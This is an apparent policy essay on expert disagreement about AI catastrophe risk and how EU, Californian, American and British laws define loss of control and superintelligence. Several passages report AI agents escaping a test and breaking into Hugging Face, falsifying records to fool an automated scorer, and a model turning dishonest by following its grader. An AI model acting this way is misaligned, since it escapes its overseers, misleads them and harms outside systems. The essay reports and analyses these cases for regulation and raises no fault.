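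The panel considered disasters of two sizes. The smaller was an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert thought this had a 62% chance of happening, the median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. The larger was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. Here the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

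| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree about how dangerous such systems would be can still give very different overall risk estimates if they disagree about when the systems will arrive.

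These are medians, which don't show how widely the individual answers vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the same panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* looks far more alarming at first. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further precautions. They put five of the 24 types above 10% even with practical, cost-effective precautions.

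The difference comes largely from how the studies define "catastrophe". In the MIT study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause, or the collapse of privacy norms. The forecasting panel's larger disaster would kill over 800 million people. An official who compared the two studies without reading the definitions would think the experts disagreed even more than they do.

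In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, so the reported expert estimate depends on which average is used.

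Critics of such surveys say that the wording of a question affects the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%, but all four mentioned outcomes like extinction. Researchers at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found little concern about extinction, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. People may also give a number when asked for one, even if they have hardly thought about the subject.

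Individual experts' estimates range from 0% to almost 100%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the informal term for such estimates, lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at 0%, Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%.

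The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), one of the sceptics, compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Chemists have made many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. In his view, AI systems have likewise improved parts of their own machinery under human direction, which is very different from a self-sustaining process. This is a reasonable doubt about a sudden explosion of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to redesign themselves first.

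An official can't settle the matter by asking a chatbot. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. This agreement is not independent evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A chatbot's answer of 10% could therefore suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

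### What lies behind the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to explain the disagreement by asking experts about their beliefs as well as their fears. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied, about two thirds of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
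|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals, that an off switch would work and that others exaggerated the danger. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to prioritize safety and to expect AI to develop its own drives. So people often accept or reject the claims about goals and control together, even though the claims are logically separate.

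The clusters are looser than those labels suggest. The academics leaned slightly towards agreeing that AIs would be tools without goals, but also that AIs would develop drives for self-preservation. It is hard to believe both, so many of them probably had no settled view.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field concludes that teaching these ideas should come first. But the cause could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. They knew slightly less than the other respondents about practical machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of not knowing enough.

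If ignorance were the main cause of experts' disagreement, long discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate.

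The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of nearly 20 percentage points by only about one point. A later journal article on such debates is titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025).

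The two sides disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. These sceptics disagreed with the other side partly about timing, but whether a catastrophe is likely this century or in a later one matters a great deal to a legislature deciding what to do now.

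The study can't show how common each view is, because it recruited people who disagreed strongly. It is also unclear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. Specialists know more about AI, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to specialise in it.

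People fitted the new evidence from the events of 2026 to what they already believed. The July break-in helped persuade Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, to resign in September and speak out about both companies. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, thought the year's incidents had "generally been security incidents", a problem his profession knows how to work on. Hall reports both reactions in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

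Even a single company can change how it explains its models' behavior within weeks. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and it attributed them more to operational mistakes than to misalignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

### A rule that passes or fails on one number

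Regulators often judge a rule by whether its expected benefits exceed its costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $50 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. The expected saving is $10 trillion multiplied by the chance of the disaster without the rule.

| Chance of the disaster without the rule | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
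| 0.1% | $10 billion | −$40 billion |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $500 billion | $450 billion |
| 20% | $2 trillion | $1.95 trillion |

The rule's break-even point is 0.5%, which falls between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. At 0.1% the rule fails because it costs five times what it saves, while at 20% it passes easily. Two honest analysts could use the same method and cost data and still reach opposite conclusions because they consulted different experts.

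Averaging doesn't fully solve this, because whoever chooses the panel can largely determine the result. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large multiples, is about 1.5%. The rule passes on either figure, and most of the medians in recent surveys are also above 0.5%. But a panel with nine sceptics for every concerned specialist would have a geometric mean of 0.2%, and the rule would fail.

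The other numbers in the calculation are just as open to dispute. Nobody has measured how much any rule reduces the chance of losing control of AI. If the rule cut the danger by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the break-even point would rise to 5%. If it cut the danger by a thousandth, the break-even point would rise to 50%. Even an expert who thinks disaster is very likely might reject the rule because they expect it to barely help.

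The MIT study notes that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. Those frameworks assume that people broadly accept the estimate. When a nuclear regulator and a power company disagree about the chance of a meltdown, they can examine the same pumps, valves and failure records. An AI company could instead dispute a regulator's estimate by citing a different panel of experts.

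### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we can't. A car insurer deals mostly with risk. Millions of similar drivers have been on the road before, so it knows roughly how many of its drivers will crash next year, though not which ones.

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. Loss of control over advanced AI fits this description well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that estimates of existential risk have no historical record or standard method behind them, so each reflects one person's judgement about how hard alignment is, how soon powerful systems will arrive and how well governments will respond. An expert's estimate of 10% therefore has a very different basis from an insurer's, which is calculated from records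 of past losses.

On some questions, researchers don't even agree on which outcomes are possible. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that we lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would probably happen if AI systems began to design their own successors. Companies have started to pursue such systems anyway.

Bronwyn Howell applies the distinction to regulation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024). Howell argues that risk management developed around older software, which engineers built to precise specifications. Generative AI produces endlessly varied outputs, and people use it in complex, changing societies. Risk management presumes some knowledge of the possible outcomes, so it cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while people learn, and prefers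 arrangements for dealing with its consequences, such as insurance and redress.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this argument. The agents turned a shared package store into a message board and recruited one another through it, which would have been hard to predict. But researchers had warned for years that agents might escape their test environments, so the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning without knowing what they would try.

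Howell prefers insurance as a way to avoid this problem, but an insurer also needs some estimate of the probability to set a price. One that believed the 20% figure would charge far more than one that believed 0.12%. Compensation works when the victims and the courts survive the harm and somebody can pay. Those conditions hold for a hacked company or a wrongly rejected loan, but not for the losses that most worry Hubinger or Yudkowsky.

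Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticises risk regulation from nearly the opposite direction. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes it as an attempt to measure risks, reduce them and accept what remains in exchange for some benefit. Risk regulation therefore starts from a decision that society will use the technology, and assumes that people can and should fix its faults. A ban makes no such assumption, and a liability regime determines who should pay after someone has been hurt.

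Kaminski was writing mainly about present harms. Suppose a city wants to use facial recognition to identify people at protests. A risk assessment might find that the software misidentifies black women too often and recommend better training data. After that fix, the city could identify every protester accurately, and some residents would think this worse. The assessment doesn't address whether the city should use the software at all, and lost dignity or autonomy is hard to quantify.

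For superintelligence too, risk regulation is sensible if developers can correct a dangerous system's faults through testing and adjustment. MIRI holds that the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, in which case accepting the remaining risk and learning from mistakes would be the wrong approach from the start. A legislature that adopts a risk framework is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that developers will be able to correct such failures.

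Kaminski would keep risk regulation, though. It can range from strict licensing to self-regulation, and she argues that a well-designed version should include elements of both precaution and liability. She objects that lawmakers have mostly chosen a light version in which companies assess their own systems. Those assessments are least reliable where the company's experts and its critics can't agree on what would count as a danger.

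### Acting early or waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars and social media fit this pattern. Advanced AI may pose a worse version of this dilemma, in which the system itself resists being changed.

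Another invented calculation shows the value of waiting. Suppose a regulator considering the same $50 billion rule thinks that the 0.1% and 20% estimates are equally likely to be right and that five years of research will show which one is. Adopting the rule now has an expected net benefit of $955 billion. Waiting, and adopting it only if the 20% estimate is right, has an expected net benefit of $975 billion, because the regulator avoids spending money on a rule that costs more than its expected benefits. Waiting is therefore worth $20 billion more, as long as the rule would work just as well in five years.

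Acting now is better if there is more than about a 2% chance that a necessary rule would come too late. But this result depends on taking the high estimate of 20% seriously. A regulator who gave it only a 1% chance of being right would lose about $20 billion on average by acting now, and should wait. The dispute between experts returns as a dispute about how long people can safely stay undecided.

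Delay by itself may not make AI development safer, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats irreversible loss of control as a hazard, a chance of disaster that accumulates over time. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance of disaster, a figure from one group's worked example, corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and spreading the same steps over twice as many months leaves that part unchanged. But if all the danger came from such steps, and researchers used the extra time to halve the danger of each one, the hazard would fall to about 0.69 and the probability to 50%.

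Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This is reasonable, because aviation and medicine became safer in much the same way. The July break-in offers some support, since it led to a lawsuit and an open letter on cyberdefence signed by more than 100 organisations. But it also led to the argument between Coxon's supporters and the security experts about what had gone wrong, and that disagreement makes the break-in less useful as a warning.

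Waiting also requires institutions that can act quickly once the evidence arrives. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The forecasting panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If those forecasts are right, a government that plans to wait for evidence is probably overestimating how fast it can act.

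### The case for precaution and the case against it

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible damage. Countries adopted a version for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle suits deep uncertainty because it doesn't require experts to agree on a probability. It also gives extra weight to avoiding irreversible mistakes, which are worse than equally likely reversible ones.

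Precaution can also shift the burden of proof. Under ordinary risk regulation, a government usually has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. A precautionary rule instead requires the developer to provide evidence of safety, which is roughly how drug regulation works. The burden falls on the developer because it has better access to the evidence and chose to build the system.

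Support for caution among researchers appears to be broader than agreement about the odds. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can agree on a precaution for different reasons, as when one researcher may fear extinction and another may only think that security teams need time to catch up.

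Opponents of precaution point out that it can harm people too. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises their view that premature rules would sacrifice AI's benefits and lose strategic ground to China. If AI can speed up the discovery of a cancer drug by three years, a three-year pause means that some patients die whom the drug would have saved. Their deaths are as real as those in an accident, though the victims are harder to identify.

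The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because inaction and regulation can both cause serious harm and the principle seems to forbid both. The American debate over a pause is an example. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Trump administration answers that the United States can't pause because China won't. Each side describes the other's policy as reckless, so regulators can't choose between them with a rule to avoid serious danger.

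Sunstein's objection counts against the strong form of the principle more than the weak one. A government can refuse to treat uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing and still compare the dangers on both sides. That comparison again requires estimates, though rough ones may be enough. A requirement that developers report serious incidents, for instance, places little burden on them and is easy to repeal, so it takes little evidence to justify, while a worldwide ban on training larger models would take far more.

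A deeper objection is that a large enough loss could justify almost any measure, however unlikely the loss is. Suppose the regulator in the invented example valued each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figure that American agencies use. Extinction would then cost $80,000 trillion, and the $50 billion rule would be justified at a probability of about 1 in 160,000. If the regulator also counted everyone who might live in the future, the required probability would be practically zero. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised reward until your expected gain exceeds the value of your wallet.

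One reply is that the estimates for AI aren't tiny. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and ordinary safety rules deal with much smaller chances. This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts the estimates, but the objection still stands if LeCun is right and the true figure is close to zero, because a calculation that includes such a large loss will support the rule whether he is right or not.

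An argument based on a tiny chance of an enormous loss can support strict licensing, but it can support the opposite rule just as easily. An opponent could suggest that strict licensing has a one-in-a-million chance of helping a dictator gain permanent control of the world, or of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from a later plague. Nobody can show that these chances are zero, and anyone can make the losses as large as they like. Once both sides argue this way, the result depends on whose invented probability is larger.

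To avoid being mugged, a regulator can ask for evidence of how the loss would happen, which the stranger in the thought experiment doesn't have. People who warn about loss of control can now point to a model that became dishonest by following its grader and to agents that broke out of a test and attacked another company. These cases support the early steps of their argument, but there is very little evidence for the later steps, in which a system keeps control permanently and uses it to destroy humanity. It is therefore reasonable to pay for precautions against another breakout, but the much more expensive measures that MIRI wants depend on those later steps.

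## How laws and bills define the danger

Legislators who want to act before researchers agree must choose a trigger, which is the fact about a company or its AI that makes a legal duty apply. Some have based the trigger on what people use a system for, others on how much computing power was used to train it, and a few on how it compares with human ability. Each choice relies on some of the four claims but not the others.

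### The European Union's two sets of rules

Most of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or helping to run a power grid, require testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places no new duties on most other software. These rules don't depend on what kind of intelligence AI is, so the same hiring rules apply to a simple statistical model and to a system with its own type of intelligence.

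Negotiators added a capability-based part for general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "significant generality". The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Officials therefore compare a model with other models and don't have to decide whether it has reached human level. The drawback is that the standard changes, since a leading model can be ordinary two years later.

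The Act contains little about escape. An explanatory passage mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the Code must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including loss of control. The Code defines this as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. A developer can sign without believing that its model has goals, because the Code only requires it to assess the risk.

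The Code's definition is broader than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely difficult or impossible. The Code's definition also covers temporary losses, such as when people can't reliably direct a model for an afternoon. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July 2026.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models. The duties for most high-risk uses were due to start that month, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act.

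One gap is that the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic has strong unreleased models too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic published in December, describes three, the latest of which scored well above the company's best public model.

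### Reportable incidents in California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also tell the state about risks from models they use only internally, which the EU Act largely leaves out. But they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

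Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident also has to happen in one of a few ways, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. One kind of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The statute doesn't define loss of control, and a model that escaped without hurting anyone would not meet this description. Another kind, which requires no injury, is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

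The law treats loss of control as a reportable incident, but it is unclear whether it would cover the July break-in, the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their confinement. Nobody reported an injury. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. A developer could argue that this was not deception "against" the company, and that the agents were in a test. A regulator could answer that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not attempts to hide it.

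S. 2938, a US Senate bill, has broader terms. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation, lists a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" among the incidents it covers, with no mention of injury. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would have officials draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". "Scheming" is hard to enforce because, as Summerfield and his colleagues found, researchers have no strong theory of what it is, so a court would have to choose one. SB 53's wording on deception is easier to apply because it describes what a model did to its developer, and nobody has to prove that the model had a hidden goal.

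### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Under the EU Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (simple calculations such as additions and multiplications). California's threshold is ten times as high. Legislators chose computing power because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, but nothing is known to change at either threshold.

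A developer can estimate the number of operations in pre-training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each fragment, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. The estimate for its pre-training is therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold.

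This kind of trigger lets a company work out before training starts whether a rule will apply, and lets a small firm easily tell that it is exempt. A model that detects a test can deliberately underperform, but that doesn't change how much computing was used to train the model.

The weakness of a threshold based on computing power is that it doesn't measure how capable a model is. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on many standard tests. The EU threshold would therefore cover GPT-4 but miss DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model.

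A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A regulator with a small staff could spend much of its time on models that were no longer near the frontier. The paper also considers a threshold that moves to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

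### Anthropic's figures for Claude

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, 机器之心 reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less". At about the same time, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave data on how the company's models had improved. It was a response to a similar release by OpenAI.

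SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pre-training. backslashN (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's figure also includes later training. Most of the year's new Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53. A company qualifies by training a single model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed it. But the duty to report incidents covers only frontier models, so SB 53 would not require a report if a Claude model below the threshold deceived Anthropic to evade monitoring, however capable the model was.

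The EU rules can handle this better because their threshold is lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, including test results, autonomy and number of users. Anyone outside Anthropic would still struggle to tell which Claude models fall below that threshold.

Lowering California's threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations could be matched the next year with about 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A threshold that follows the largest training run would do even worse, because it would rise while the computing needed for a dangerous ability fell. SB 53 does require California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions.

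backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion about international agreements. Some proposals would have governments monitor every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need much less computing than outsiders thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could be enough. This is a serious problem for such plans, though not a fatal one, since Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

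OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed another stand-in, pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text and so falls as the model improves. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures what the computing achieved, a developer couldn't stay under a limit by using less computing to get the same result. But as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

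### The American bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act directly compares AI with people. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it.

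Sanders and Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, 2026. Their summary covered any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The Act also included systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. This threshold is much closer to most definitions of AGI than to superintelligence, which normally means greatly exceeding human abilities.

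Today's leading models plausibly meet that definition. They match or beat most people at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzle games. Because "a broad range" does not mean every task, GPT-6 Astra's poor results in office work would not exclude it. If OpenAI's president is right that Astra amounts to AGI, it easily meets the definition. Even someone who disagrees with him might have to accept that Astra matches people in a broad range of fields.

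The text the sponsors introduced on September 23 is narrower. It covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations.

The narrower wording still leaves open which people and which tasks count. A model might beat the average adult at 60 of 100 listed tasks but beat specialists at only 30. It would be superintelligent if "human" means the average adult, but legal if it means a specialist. A different list could reverse either result. The same choices make a general intelligence score depend on its weights, but here a wrong choice can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

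The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This part probably matters more than the definition of superintelligence because a single such trait is enough for a system to be banned.

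### Whether the ban would cover AI that already exists

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are already developing. The traits it lists include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors attributed both abilities to current models. Schlangen adds that the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

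Developers' own statements support this reading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build the next version of themselves. It is harder to establish whether they "greatly" accelerate research. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators warn that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, which a court would need to apply the word "greatly".

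The trait of deceiving humans covers even more systems, because any chatbot that can write a convincing excuse for missing a party has some capacity to deceive. Read literally, a ban on possessing such a system could apply to a hobbyist who has downloaded a free model.

Schlangen also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law already restricts explosives and dangerous germs for the harm they could do. Punishing people for possessing something dangerous is fair if they can tell what is forbidden, so the bill's vagueness is the more serious fault.

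Sanders and Casar may not see the bill's reach as a mistake. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar describes existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". The sponsors point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems, and that all three had promised to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards. They present the bill as holding the companies to those promises. The proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a system with a banned trait might be repaired instead of destroyed.

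Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause has a threshold, so it would not cover every system, but the bill's list of traits might extend the ban to a medical model that could also help to design a pathogen.

Some people who want strong regulation oppose the bill too. Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, is open to a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Casar now favours first passing a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. Schlangen found that the existing bill uses that phrase only once and doesn't define it, so the skinny bill would need new drafting.

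### The British bill

A bill in the British Parliament leaves out human-level performance. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, and Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose it on September 8, 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under this definition, a narrow system that could disable the country's defences might qualify even if it was useless at everything else, while writing better novels than any person would not be enough.

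This definition suits the bill's purpose better than a comparison with human thought, because it describes the danger. It also avoids the dispute about whether superintelligence is achievable or well defined. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange in which this was still a subject of "ongoing debate". But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the British army, so prosecutors would rely on indirect evidence.

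The draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A system has to be able to do these things without meaningful human direction. Judging by the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra already has the skill of attacking computer systems. The AI that ran a shop lost $62,000, so it showed little ability to acquire money.

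Unlike under the American bill, having a precursor skill would not make a system illegal. Developing superintelligence with "reckless disregard" for the risk would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If a developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk, so the prosecutor would not have to prove it. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or acted as no reasonable person would have.

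The draft is harsher on automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself if done intentionally. The draft could also hinder defence against cyberattacks. A security company that trained a model to find flaws in hospital software would be improving the model's ability to attack computers, and the company could not use the project's intended benefits as an excuse. Ministers would have to keep the burdens proportionate, explain their reasoning to Parliament before making the detailed rules, and review it at least every six months. These duties might soften the effect, but security researchers would still depend on how ministers used their powers.

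Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel as saying in his speech that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. The bill's definition does not require this, so an obedient system controlled by a hostile government could meet it.

### Who has to prove what

When experts can't agree whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Under the American bill, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and win approval before deploying it, so a model whose safety was in doubt would stay off the market.

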